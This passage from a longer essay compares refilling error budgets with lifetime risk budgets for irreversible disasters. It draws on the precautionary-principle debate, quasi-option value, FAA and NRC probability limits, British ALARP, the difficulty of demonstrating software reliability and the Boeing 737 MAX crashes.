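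Promising zero accidents may even backfire. Hochstein cites a study by Fred Sherratt and Andrew Dainty, who found that British construction companies with an explicit zero-accident policy had more major injuries and deaths than companies without one. The companies with such policies may have done more dangerous work. But a promise of zero also gives people a reason to hide small accidents, and near misses on other sites or rigs can be the best warning available.

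Klein has good reason to avoid probabilities, because nobody can estimate them accurately without many examples. But when a team decides that a fix is too expensive, it accepts some chance of the loss, even if it never writes down a number. If the only official figure is zero, nobody outside the team can see how much risk it has accepted, or object. The team could make the decision visible without inventing probabilities by listing the scenarios it found and left unfixed, with the name of the person who accepted each one.

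## Whether a budget makes sense when one failure is irreversible

An error budget counts only failures that have already happened. This matters little for a website, but it can be seriously misleading for a dam, a new chemical or a nuclear plant, because one failure may do harm that nobody can undo.

### The assumptions behind an error budget

Operators who rely on an error budget assume that failures are numerous, small and countable. They also assume that the service recovers, that a warning comes before the worst damage, and that whoever sets the tolerance bears much of the loss. These assumptions are only roughly true even at Google, which points out that a failed sign-up by a new user is different from a failed background check for new email. Google still finds the overall success rate a reasonable approximation in many cases, which works because no single request matters very much.

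A percentage target stops being useful when a single failure is enormous. An objective that a dam should hold on 99.9% of days would permit a collapse about every three years. The dam would have a perfect record and a full error budget until the day it collapsed.

Failures can't be counted against an error budget when nobody can tell which harms a product caused. If a chemical adds a few hundred cancers to the many thousands that a country would have anyway, no doctor can say which patients got cancer because of it. The manufacturer would appear to have plenty of budget left because the deaths its chemical caused would go uncounted.

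A rolling window also makes sense only if things return to normal within the window. Google can stop counting a failure after four weeks because by then users are searching and reading email as before. But a contaminated aquifer can take centuries to regenerate, as Morone and Woodhouse point out in *Averting Catastrophe* (1988), so a four-week window would stop counting the contamination long before anyone could drink the water.

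Morone and Woodhouse, who studied how the United States regulates dangerous technologies, also note that persuasive evidence that the pesticide DDT was harmful took some 25 years to accumulate, and that evidence about lead and asbestos took even longer. A burn-rate alert is useful because engineers can undo a bad release soon after it goes out, whereas nobody can undo 25 years of spraying.

Google has a reason to choose a sensible target, because it loses users and revenue when its services fail. But a company that buries waste which might leak in 300 years saves money by choosing a loose target, and the people a leak would harm haven't been born yet and can't object.

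Morone and Woodhouse argue that people can learn by trial and error only if they can bear the effects of a mistake and get clear feedback fairly soon. An error budget is a formal version of trial and error, so both conditions apply to it.

### A record without failures

Suppose a gambler stakes everything he owns on each roll of a die. If he rolls a one, he loses it all and can never play again. Otherwise he wins $1,000. After three lucky rolls he is $3,000 richer and has had no failures, so by the rules of an error budget he hasn't spent anything and can afford to keep rolling. But at the start, he had a 42% chance of losing everything by this point:

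| Rolls | Chance of losing everything by then |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% |
| 3 | 42.1% |
| 6 | 66.5% |
| 10 | 83.8% |
| 20 | 97.4% |

Suppose a gambler keeps rolling a fair six-sided die and is ruined if he rolls a one. However many safe rolls he has made, his chance of ruin on the next roll is still one in six. His error budget will show no failure until he rolls a one, and by then a rule that tells him to stop is no use.

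His three good rolls would be some evidence if he weren't sure about the die. Suppose he first thought it equally likely that the die was normal or that it had no losing side. A player with a normal die survives three rolls 58% of the time, so he should now lower his estimate of the chance that it is normal from 50% to 37%. That is still far too high for someone about to bet his house.

To avoid the gambler's mistake, an organisation needs a risk budget, which limits the probability of a failure that may not have happened yet. The organisation deducts each decision's estimated risk from the budget before it knows the outcome, and doesn't add the risk back if the outcome is good. With a risk budget of 20%, the gambler could roll once, using 16.7%, and would then have to stop.

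### How small risks add up

If each decision has a probability p of causing the disaster, the chance of getting through one safely is 1 − p. The chance of getting through n independent decisions is that number multiplied by itself n times. This gives the cumulative risk, the chance of at least one disaster:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 50 important decisions each carry an independent 1% risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. A committee that considers the decisions one at a time may find each risk acceptable and approve all 50 without discussing the combined risk.

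By the same formula, an organisation that wants to keep the total risk of 100 decisions under 1% has to limit the risk of each to about 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

Decisions are often not independent. If 50 projects all rely on the same safety calculation, and there is a 1% chance that it is wrong and would ruin every one of them, the total risk is 1%. If each project had a separate, independent 1% risk, the total would be 39%. Adding up the risks gives an upper limit that holds however the decisions are linked, so 50 risks of 1% can never come to more than 50%. A company with a total risk budget of 1% can therefore give ten departments 0.1% each without working out how their projects affect one another.

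The risk of disaster per decision, p, is hard to estimate. A risk budget relies on a forecast rather than the measurements used in an error budget, and experience can rarely confirm a forecast of something so unlikely. After 100 decisions without a disaster, the true risk could still be as high as 3% per decision, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 decisions without a disaster. An organisation therefore has to rely on models, expert judgement and tests of individual parts, and the people who want to go ahead have a reason to produce a low number.

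### Why surviving doesn't restore the budget

A risk budget that doesn't refill may seem unfair. A gambler who has survived three rolls faces the same future as one who has just sat down, because his earlier risks can no longer hurt him. If the newcomer may roll once, it seems the survivor should be allowed to as well.

A lifetime limit applies to the whole plan, assessed at the start. Someone who allows himself one more roll each time he survives is following a plan to roll until he loses. Likewise, an organisation that promises a total risk of no more than 1% but spends a new 1% budget every year will have taken a 39% risk after 50 years. An organisation can choose a yearly limit instead, as some regulated industries do, but it should say so and work out the total risk.

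An organisation can still legitimately gain room in its budget. If it cancels a project before the risk begins, it can use that project's share elsewhere. If new evidence shows that its planned projects are safer than it thought, it can take on more of them.

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) turn this arithmetic into a rule for public policy. They use the word "ruin" for any loss from which a system can't recover, such as a gambler's loss of his whole fortune or the extinction of a species. Mathematically, ruin is an absorbing barrier, so a process that reaches it ends there. In their example, anyone who takes a one in 10,000 risk of ruin once will almost certainly be fine, but whatever justified taking it once will seem to justify taking it again. At one exposure a day, the cumulative risk passes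 50% after 19 years. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

They also measure harm by how much is destroyed and how long the destruction lasts. Because ruin is permanent, they treat its harm as infinite, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Comparing costs with benefits would then be pointless. Experience doesn't help either, because there is no evidence of ruin until it happens. They argue that doubts about a scientific model call for more caution, because extreme outcomes become more likely the less anyone knows. By this reasoning, someone who distrusts climate models should want stricter climate policies.

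Taleb and colleagues apply their rule only to harm that could spread through a whole system and in which a single event could outweigh all the others combined. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power, because accidents would stay local, but not for genetically modified crops, which they say can spread uncontrollably. A critic could therefore accept the mathematics but reject their conclusion about crops by disputing that the harm could be global.

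The claim that ruin eventually becomes certain holds if the risk stays the same each time, but not if people reduce it fast enough. If the first decision carries a 1% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 2%, however many decisions follow.

Treating the harm as infinite causes a bigger problem. If any chance of ruin outweighs everything else, a one-in-a-billion chance is as bad as one in two, and nobody can choose between two plans that both carry some risk. Taleb and colleagues avoid this by treating some risks as practically zero, on the grounds that the earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because people could only observe an earth that had survived. And once people may ignore a small enough probability, they have to set a threshold, which is in effect a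 risk budget, though possibly a tiny one.

### The cost of allowing no errors

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that trying to rule out disasters could itself be dangerous. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter written just after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argues that people learn only by making mistakes. Scientists reject theories that fail, voters remove bad governments, and engineers fix the faults in early models. "Trial without error" is his phrase for the demand that nobody try anything without a guarantee against mistakes. Since it is extremely expensive to prove that no harm will occur, this demand would stop almost everything new, and he thinks it would have stopped the steam engine.

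Wildavsky contrasts anticipation, preventing dangers before they occur, with resilience, the capacity to recover from the unexpected. A society needs some of each, but money spent on preventing imaginary disasters isn't available for dealing with a real one. Expensive precautions also drive out small companies, leaving a few large organisations that do everything the same way, so an unexpected failure is more likely to be catastrophic. He recommends using many different energy sources, and says he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the industry.

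He also objects to adding a "conservative" margin after a risk assessment. The assessment already accounts for how likely and how bad each outcome is, so an extra margin may just reflect the policy the assessor wanted all along.

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm but considers resilience usually better. According to *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, Reason's review of the book, he imagines very large numbers of people making small ventures into the unknown, with some coming to harm and everyone else learning what to avoid.

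Learning from failure is a strong argument for error budgets, but it applies only when someone is left to learn. When a test pilot dies in a badly designed aircraft, the loss is irreversible for the pilot, but engineers can still correct the design and the industry can learn from the death. If a failure could destroy the whole industry, or everyone who depends on it, there would be no such chance to learn.

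Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they couldn't recover. Taleb and colleagues leave local harms to ordinary risk management. The two sides therefore agree on more than their tone suggests. They mainly disagree about how many risks are catastrophic, and whether a new technology's supporters or its opponents have to prove their case.

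Wildavsky is also right that doing nothing can do harm. The Hudson Institute's *Technological Innovation* similarly says that people are tempted to ignore the harm done by mistakes of omission. Suppose a new medicine would save 500 lives a year, but there is a 2% chance that it has an undiscovered side effect that would kill 10,000 people before anyone noticed. Another year of tests would find it. Waiting would lose 500 lives and save 200 on average (2% of 10,000), so the company should release the medicine. If the side effect could kill 100,000 people, waiting would save 2,000 on average, and the company should run the tests. Every death in this example is irreversible, so knowing that a failure is irreversible isn't enough to tell which choice is more cautious.

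No one can reduce the risk to zero, either. Morone and Woodhouse cite the Delaney amendment, an American rule that banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. As chemists learn to detect a few parts per trillion, they will find traces of something objectionable in virtually all food. A regulator who insists on zero would have to ban almost all food or quietly ignore the rule.

### When it pays to wait

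Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, found a reason for caution that doesn't count the same danger twice. They considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it would be if left alone. Preserving the area leaves open the choice to develop it later, but development can't be undone.

Suppose a government can clear a forest for farming, which would earn 60 now and 100 later. If it keeps the forest, it earns 20 now. Later, there is a 40% chance that the forest turns out to be worth 300, perhaps because of a valuable plant, and a 60% chance that it is worth only 20:

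| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Clear it now | 60 + 100 | 160 |
| Keep it for ever | 20 + (40% × 300) + (60% × 20) | 152 |
| Keep it now and decide later | 20 + (40% × 300) + (60% × 100) | 200 |

A government that compares only the first two choices will clear the forest. But if it will learn the forest's value before it has to choose again, it does better to wait, because it can still clear the forest later if it finds nothing valuable there. The chance to learn adds 48 to the value of keeping the forest for now. Arrow and Fisher call this amount quasi-option value.

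Under their argument, an irreversible action can still be right. If clearing the forest earned 120 now instead of 60, the government should do it immediately, since the total of 220 is more than it could expect from waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress this point in *Quasi-Option Value*, in reply to critics. They object to ignoring the chance of learning, because doing so always makes preservation look less attractive than it is.

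The argument depends on how people learn. Fisher and Hanemann accept that the case for at least some development is stronger when people can learn only by going ahead. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the Californian coast. But biologists can study a forest's plants without cutting it down. Wildavsky assumes that most knowledge comes from trying things, while Arrow and Fisher assume that people will learn whether or not anyone develops the land. Neither assumption is right in general, so each decision requires identifying the unanswered question and the smallest or safest trial that would answer it.

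There is little evidence on how much difference this makes in practice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, found only a handful of estimates. A 2002 study by Bulte and colleagues of Costa Rican forests found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world.

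Waiting can also do irreversible damage. Money spent on preventing climate change is gone if the danger turns out to be small, but the planet continues to warm while governments wait. The OECD recommends counting both losses. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) suggests that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm should buy an "option" to prevent it later, much as an investor pays for the right to buy shares. When waiting does irreversible damage too, keeping that option open may mean acting early.

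### Degrees of irreversibility

Sunstein (2008) later observed in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in only one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back, and if a company delays drilling for oil in Alaska by five years, nobody gets the oil when they otherwise would have. "Irreversible" needs a narrower meaning than this to be useful.

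Sunstein thinks people use "irreversible" in two ways. Sometimes they mean that a decision closes off choices they might want later, and then it is worth paying extra to keep those choices. At other times they mean that nothing else can replace what they would lose, as with an extinct species. A government can't make up for that loss by building a road of equal value, even though the species isn't infinitely valuable.

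Many losses are partly reversible. The OECD notes that after farmers clear an ancient forest, people may be able to grow a similar-looking one with different ecological features. For losses like these, a budget could refill at the pace of recovery. If a forest takes 80 years to grow back, a fire should count against the budget for 80 years rather than four weeks. If recovery takes longer than anyone can plan for, the budget is in practice a lifetime budget.

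### Budgeting the warnings instead

Morone and Woodhouse advise limiting the damage a mistake can do so that people can keep learning by trial and error. Pilots, for example, practise emergencies in simulators, where they can crash without hurting anyone. When feedback is too slow, people can try several methods at once, as the Manhattan Project did to enrich uranium for the first atomic bomb because it couldn't wait to see which process worked. Taleb and colleagues similarly recommend changing a plan so that ruin is no longer a possible outcome. When engineers can't contain the damage, a common compromise is to set a budget for events that come before the disaster.

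Suppose a company has a fuel tank that must never overflow. When the fuel passes a high mark, an automatic valve should stop more from coming in, and the company estimates that the valve fails once in 1,000 times. If it will accept a 1% chance of an overflow during the tank's life, it can let the fuel pass the mark ten times:

10 × 0.1% = 1%

After the sixth high level, the staff have used 60% of the lifetime budget, although nothing has spilled. If the company then installs a valve that fails once in 10,000 times, the remaining 0.4% risk will cover 40 more high levels instead of four. Counting high levels combines the strengths of both kinds of budget, because the company measures how often it comes close to a spill and has to estimate only the chance that the valve then fails.

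However, a count of high levels is misleading if the estimate of how often the valve fails is wrong. If the valve fails once in 100 times, ten high levels carry a 9.6% risk of at least one failure, and a valve that has worked 100 times in a row could easily have that failure rate. A long run of successes may even increase the risk, because staff may start to treat the high mark as harmless and put off maintaining the valve.

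The budget also covers only overflows that begin with a recorded warning. It excludes a burst pipe or a lightning strike, just as the injury count on Deepwater Horizon didn't cover the pressure in the well. If the tank uses the same gauge to record high levels and to close the valve, a stuck gauge disables both. The count then stays at zero while the tank fills to the brim, so the company should use a separate gauge for each.

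A company can check some of this by asking how past disasters at similar sites began. If most of them followed events that the company already counts, its budget probably covers the main danger. Otherwise, a low count is weak evidence that the company is safe. The company should also make sure that people have time to act between the warning and the disaster, and that staff don't hide warnings to protect the budget.

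Some disasters have no milder version that happens often enough to count, and others are so new that nobody knows what the warning signs would be. Because an organisation facing one of these has nothing to count, it has to decide what probability of disaster it will accept, and then persuade other people that the actual probability is lower.

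## Limits on the probability of disaster in aviation and nuclear power

For decades, aviation and nuclear regulators have set numerical tolerances for irreversible accidents. These tolerances are risk budgets, so a company has to argue that it will stay within them before an aircraft carries passengers or a reactor starts up. Regulators have found it easier to choose the numbers than to check whether a design meets them.

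### One in a billion per flight hour

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies airliners in the United States, makes manufacturers classify each way a system could fail by the harm it would do. The worse the harm, the less likely the failure has to be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives this scale:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
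|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience for passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

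The last figure comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials estimated that airliners had about one severe accident per million flight hours, and that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of these. They concluded that Concorde's systems should cause less than one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft was impractical, so the officials later assumed that there were no more than 100 catastrophic failures to consider and gave each an equal share:

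1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion

Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in total. A failure with a probability of one in a billion per hour has about a 9% chance of happening at least once in that time. If the aircraft type had 100 such possible failures, each exactly at the limit, the fleet would have about nine accidents on average. The FAA says that its figures are not accident-rate goals, and it has kept them because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

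With a few exceptions, the FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however rarely the part breaks. Designers have to assume that any component may break on any flight. This is a design constraint, like Google's rule that certain losses must never occur. One exception covers failures that would be catastrophic only in extremely unlikely flying conditions. Another covers failures so implausible that any experienced engineer would rule them out, though a manufacturer may not use probabilities to argue that a failure is implausible. Separate rules cover some other cases, such as an engine that breaks apart and throws out debris.

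### Dividing the limit with a fault tree

To check whether a design meets the limit, engineers draw a fault tree. They write the disaster at the top and work down through the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. If two independent failures must both happen, engineers multiply their probabilities. If either failure is enough, they add the probabilities, though the sum is slightly too high when both failures could happen.

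Suppose an aircraft crashes if it loses both of its control computers or both of its hydraulic pumps. The limit on the probability of a crash is one in a billion per flight hour, and flights last an hour. The main computer fails once in a million hours. The backup fails once in 100,000 hours, but nobody notices until mechanics test it, which they do every 50 hours. The chance that it is already broken when the crew needs it is therefore at most 50 in 100,000, or 1 in 2,000. Each pump fails once in 50,000 hours.

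| Event | Calculation | Probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Both computers fail | 1/1,000,000 × 1/2,000 | 0.5 in a billion |
| Both pumps fail | 1/50,000 × 1/50,000 | 0.4 in a billion |
| Either pair fails | 0.5 + 0.4 | 0.9 in a billion |

The design just meets the limit, and this result depends on the maintenance schedule. If the airline tested the backup computer every 500 hours, the first figure would rise to five in a billion and the design would no longer meet the limit.

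The FAA doesn't let a manufacturer make up for a very unreliable backup with a very reliable main system. In one of its examples, the hidden failure has a probability of 4 in 1,000 and the other failure 2.5 in 10 million. The two probabilities multiply to exactly 1 in a billion, but the FAA would reject the combination because hidden failures should normally have a probability of no more than 1 in 1,000.

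The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose that one pump failure in 1,000 comes from contaminated fluid that stops both pumps. The probability of losing both is then at least 1/50,000 × 1/1,000, or 20 in a billion, which is 50 times the figure in the table. Buying better pumps may not help, because contaminated fluid could still stop both.

In 1989, a fan disk broke apart in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 over Iowa. Debris disabled all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems, and 112 people died in the crash landing. Engineers now look for shared causes of failure by examining everything installed in the same part of an aircraft, considering outside events such as bird strikes and burst tyres, and checking for shared design or maintenance errors. If a manufacturer can't show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA treats the whole set as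 one failure, so a catastrophic common cause would normally break the single-failure rule.

### The American goals for nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases its safety goals, adopted in 1986, on the risk to people who live near a plant. Their risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. If 5 in 10,000 people die in other accidents each year, a reactor may add at most 5 in 10 million. Their risk of dying from cancer because of the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

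Operators would have to calculate how radiation spreads and whom it kills to check these goals directly. The NRC therefore also uses limits on two earlier events. Core damage, in which the fuel overheats and may melt, should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation per reactor. A large early release, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before neighbours can leave, should happen less than once in 100,000 years. (The 1986 statement had proposed one in a million for any large release.)

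The goals are policy, not binding regulations, but the NRC uses limits derived from them when it makes decisions. An operator that wants to change a plant, for example by testing a pump less often, estimates how much the change would raise the yearly risk of core damage. The NRC will generally consider an increase of less than 1 in a million. It considers increases of up to 1 in 100,000 if the plant's total risk is below about 1 in 10,000, and normally rejects larger ones. A safer plant therefore has more freedom to make changes, like a software team with plenty of error budget, although its margin is based on calculated risk rather than recent performance.

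A limit on the risk from each reactor can still allow a substantial risk across all of them. If 94 reactors were each exactly at the core-damage limit, the chance of at least one such accident in 40 years would be about 31%. World experience is roughly consistent with a risk of this size. Reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so at the American limit there should have been about two accidents. There have been three major ones, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, not counting smaller partial meltdowns. If the expected number were two, there would be three or more about a third of the time. But most of these reactors were outside the NRC's authority, and their designs differ greatly, so the comparison can't show whether American plants meet the limit.

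Yearly averages can also hide short periods of high risk. NRC (1998) considered a separate goal for temporary conditions, such as maintenance with the cooling water partly drained. Suppose a reactor's yearly risk is normally 1 in 100,000, but for one week the risk is 100 times as high. The average for the year is about 3 in 100,000, well within the limit. The FAA deals with this problem by making manufacturers assess a failure over only the part of the flight when it matters, such as landing.

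The health goals also leave out harms such as long-term displacement. At Fukushima, radiation caused no prompt deaths, but more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. A similar accident could add little to an individual neighbour's risk of death and still make a town uninhabitable for years. In 1996, the NRC's advisory committee recommended making a limit on core damage a fundamental goal, a proposal that NRC (1998) discusses. This would at least count every meltdown, whether or not people escaped in time.

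The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has called the plants' risk calculations too optimistic. It objected that they covered only damage to the reactor core and ignored the pools where plants keep used fuel. It also complained that the NRC required owners to do the calculations but set no minimum standards. The NRC has since endorsed an industry standard, which answers part of the second complaint. The first complaint remains important for any risk budget, because a plant can meet a limit on core damage and still be dangerous for a reason the calculation leaves out.

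### The British duty to keep reducing risk

British regulators add a duty that continues after a company has met the limit. The HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, from the Health and Safety Executive, traces the approach to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations, which divided risks into three regions. The HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended it to other industries and suggested boundaries:

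| Region | Risk of death per person per year | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between the two boundaries | Reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below about 1 in a million | Maintain the existing precautions |

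The phrase "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) comes from a legal duty. The leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), concerned whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. According to the HSE, the Court of Appeal held that a company must weigh the risk against the measures needed to remove it, and give cost less weight when the risk is greater. A company can refuse a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

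Suppose a company could install a barrier that would cut the yearly risk of death for each of 100 workers from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 40,000. Over 20 years, the barrier would prevent 0.05 deaths on average. If the company values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is worth £100,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject a barrier that costs £150,000. Under the British rule, the company would probably have to install it, because a cost of 1.5 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. The company could refuse a barrier that costs £2 million, or 20 times the benefit.

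Google wants a team that beats its reliability target to use the spare error budget for faster releases. The British approach is almost the opposite, because a company whose risk is well below the upper limit must still adopt any reasonable improvement and can't treat the difference as permission to take more risk. This suits irreversible harm, since reducing the risk is valuable even when no limit requires it. It also makes the duty less predictable, because a company can't tell from a single number when it has done enough.

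Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues argue in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry often gets these targets wrong. One easy mistake is to compare each hazard separately with a boundary meant for a person's total risk. A worker who faces 20 hazards, each with a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, has a total yearly risk of about 1 in 500. That is twice the upper boundary, although each hazard looks tolerable by itself.

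British regulators still use the approach. In June 2025, the HSE was rewriting its guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles. Tolerability is also central to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's framework for decisions.

### What a clean record can prove

All these limits require someone to show that a very small probability is below the limit. The most direct way is to run the system and count failures. If there are none, statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to estimate how high the probability of failure could plausibly be.

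Suppose a system has an unknown probability p of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. To find a 95% upper bound, take the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the risk is at most about 1 in 100.

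Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. One aircraft flying continuously would need 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, even if it was bad luck.

Manufacturers can avoid such tests for hardware. They can show that a pump fails less than once in 100,000 hours by running 100 pumps for 3,000 hours each without a failure. They can then use two pumps and multiply the failure probabilities, provided they can justify treating the failures as independent. Running the same program on two computers doesn't protect against a programming error in this way, because both will make the same mistake when they receive the same input.

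### Why software is harder

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examined three ways of showing that software is reliable enough for life-critical uses. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, used the example of a program that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Per hour, that is ten times stricter than the FAA's limit.

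Their first method was ordinary testing, without looking inside the program. Even waiting for just one failure would take more than a million years on average with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They thought few companies could afford to test more than ten copies.

The second method was to fix errors as they appeared and predict how fast the program would improve. In an earlier NASA experiment, one program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as testers fixed its first few errors. Butler and Finelli drew a line through these results and extended it to the required level. The program would reach that level after 23 fixes, but finding just the last error would take about 340,000 years. For five other programs, the times were between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Butler and Finelli generously assumed that the improvement would continue at the same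 rate.

For the third method, separate teams write three versions of a program, and the aircraft follows the majority. Suppose each version gives a wrong answer once in a million inputs and receives one input a second. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two versions are wrong together at some point in an hour is:

3 × (1/1,000,000)² × 3,600 ≈ 1 in 93 million

If the errors are not independent, the chance could be as high as about 1 in 100. Programmers may well make the same mistakes, since they work from the same specification and find the same parts difficult. Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 versions of one program, giving each one a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

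Dependent programs can look independent even after a long test. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a risk of joint failure of 3 in 10 billion, which is more than 300 times too low.

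In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by asking what a reasonable person should believe after a successful test. Someone who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it about an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Anyone who is confident after a test of realistic length that a program will fail no more than once per billion hours must have been almost as confident beforehand. Good development methods and a simple design can justify some confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini found no way to use this evidence to support such a low failure rate.

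Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that tests can't demonstrate the low failure probabilities aviation needs, but questions whether the software itself has to achieve them. Pilots or other equipment may stop a software failure from becoming an accident, and engineers can correct a fault after it first appears. This argument is reasonable if most failures are survivable, but much weaker if the first failure may kill everyone on board or if the safeguards fail too.

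### Rigour in place of a number

Aviation regulators responded by prescribing how companies develop software. The FAA accepts that engineers can't test every state of a complex system, so it requires more care where a malfunction could do more harm. Its guidance recognises the industry standard DO-178C, which sorts software into five levels. Software whose failure could be catastrophic must meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 for software whose failure would have only minor effects.

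The objectives cover planning, reviews, tests and records. At the strictest level, engineers must trace every requirement to the code that carries it out and test each condition in a decision. If a program should warn when an aircraft is low and its wheels are up, the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself.

Nobody assigns the finished program a probability of failure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes an explanation that methods for predicting reliability from development records were left out because they "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". An aircraft whose hardware has a calculated risk of one in a billion may therefore contain software with no comparable figure.

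This is more honest than inventing a number, and the good record of modern airliners suggests that it works reasonably well. But that record also reflects skilled pilots, backup systems and decades of learning from accidents, so it doesn't show how much the software standard contributes. The standard mainly checks that a program meets its requirements, so a company can follow dangerous requirements perfectly and still build a dangerous aircraft.

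### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report of September 2019, Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic, assuming that pilots would recognise and correct the problem. Boeing tested the nose-down movement in a simulator but did not reproduce the sensor fault. In the actual flights, that fault also set off several other warnings, so the crews had much more to work out.

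Boeing could let MCAS rely on one sensor at a time because it had classified the failure as major. The rules allow a major failure once in 100,000 hours and allow a single fault to cause it. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, the limit would have been 10,000 times stricter and the single-failure rule would have prohibited the design. MCAS did what its requirements specified, so more careful programming would not have prevented the crashes.

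The FAA considers it impossible to put reliable probabilities on pilots' mistakes. Under its 2024 guidance, a manufacturer may still assume that the crew will respond correctly if a problem is recognisable and the response isn't too demanding. In a fault tree, the crew's probability of failure is then zero. Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours and one crew in 100 can't cope. The risk of a crash is then one in ten million per hour, which is 100 times the catastrophic limit. The FAA does ask manufacturers to check the assumption with pilots and other specialists, and in complex cases with simulators. After the crashes, Congress also told the FAA to make manufacturers document failures and pilots' response times more clearly.

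Experience can disprove a very low probability much faster than it can confirm one. Airlines received their first MAX aircraft in May 2017 and had received fewer than 400 by March 2019, by which time two had crashed. Even if all 400 had flown day and night for those 22 months, a failure with a probability of one in a billion per hour would have had less than a 1% chance of causing a single crash.

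After the first crash, the FAA's own analysis, which a congressional committee published in December 2019, estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. This clearly exceeded a risk budget, but the FAA judged the danger acceptable for the time a repair would take. It told airlines to remind pilots of the correct procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

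### Learning from accidents that almost happened

The evening before the first crash, MCAS repeatedly pushed down the nose of the same aircraft on another flight. That crew regained control by switching off the electric motor that moved the tail surface, and landed safely. Their report left out important details, and the aircraft flew again the next morning.

The NRC has studied events like this since 1979. It calls them accident precursors, and it calculates how likely core damage was, given what had already gone wrong. Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power while one of its two emergency generators is broken. The other generator starts and nothing worse happens. If it fails once in 50 attempts, and workers would then have failed to restore power in time once in 20, the event came within 1 in 1,000 of core damage:

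1/50 × 1/20 = 1/1,000

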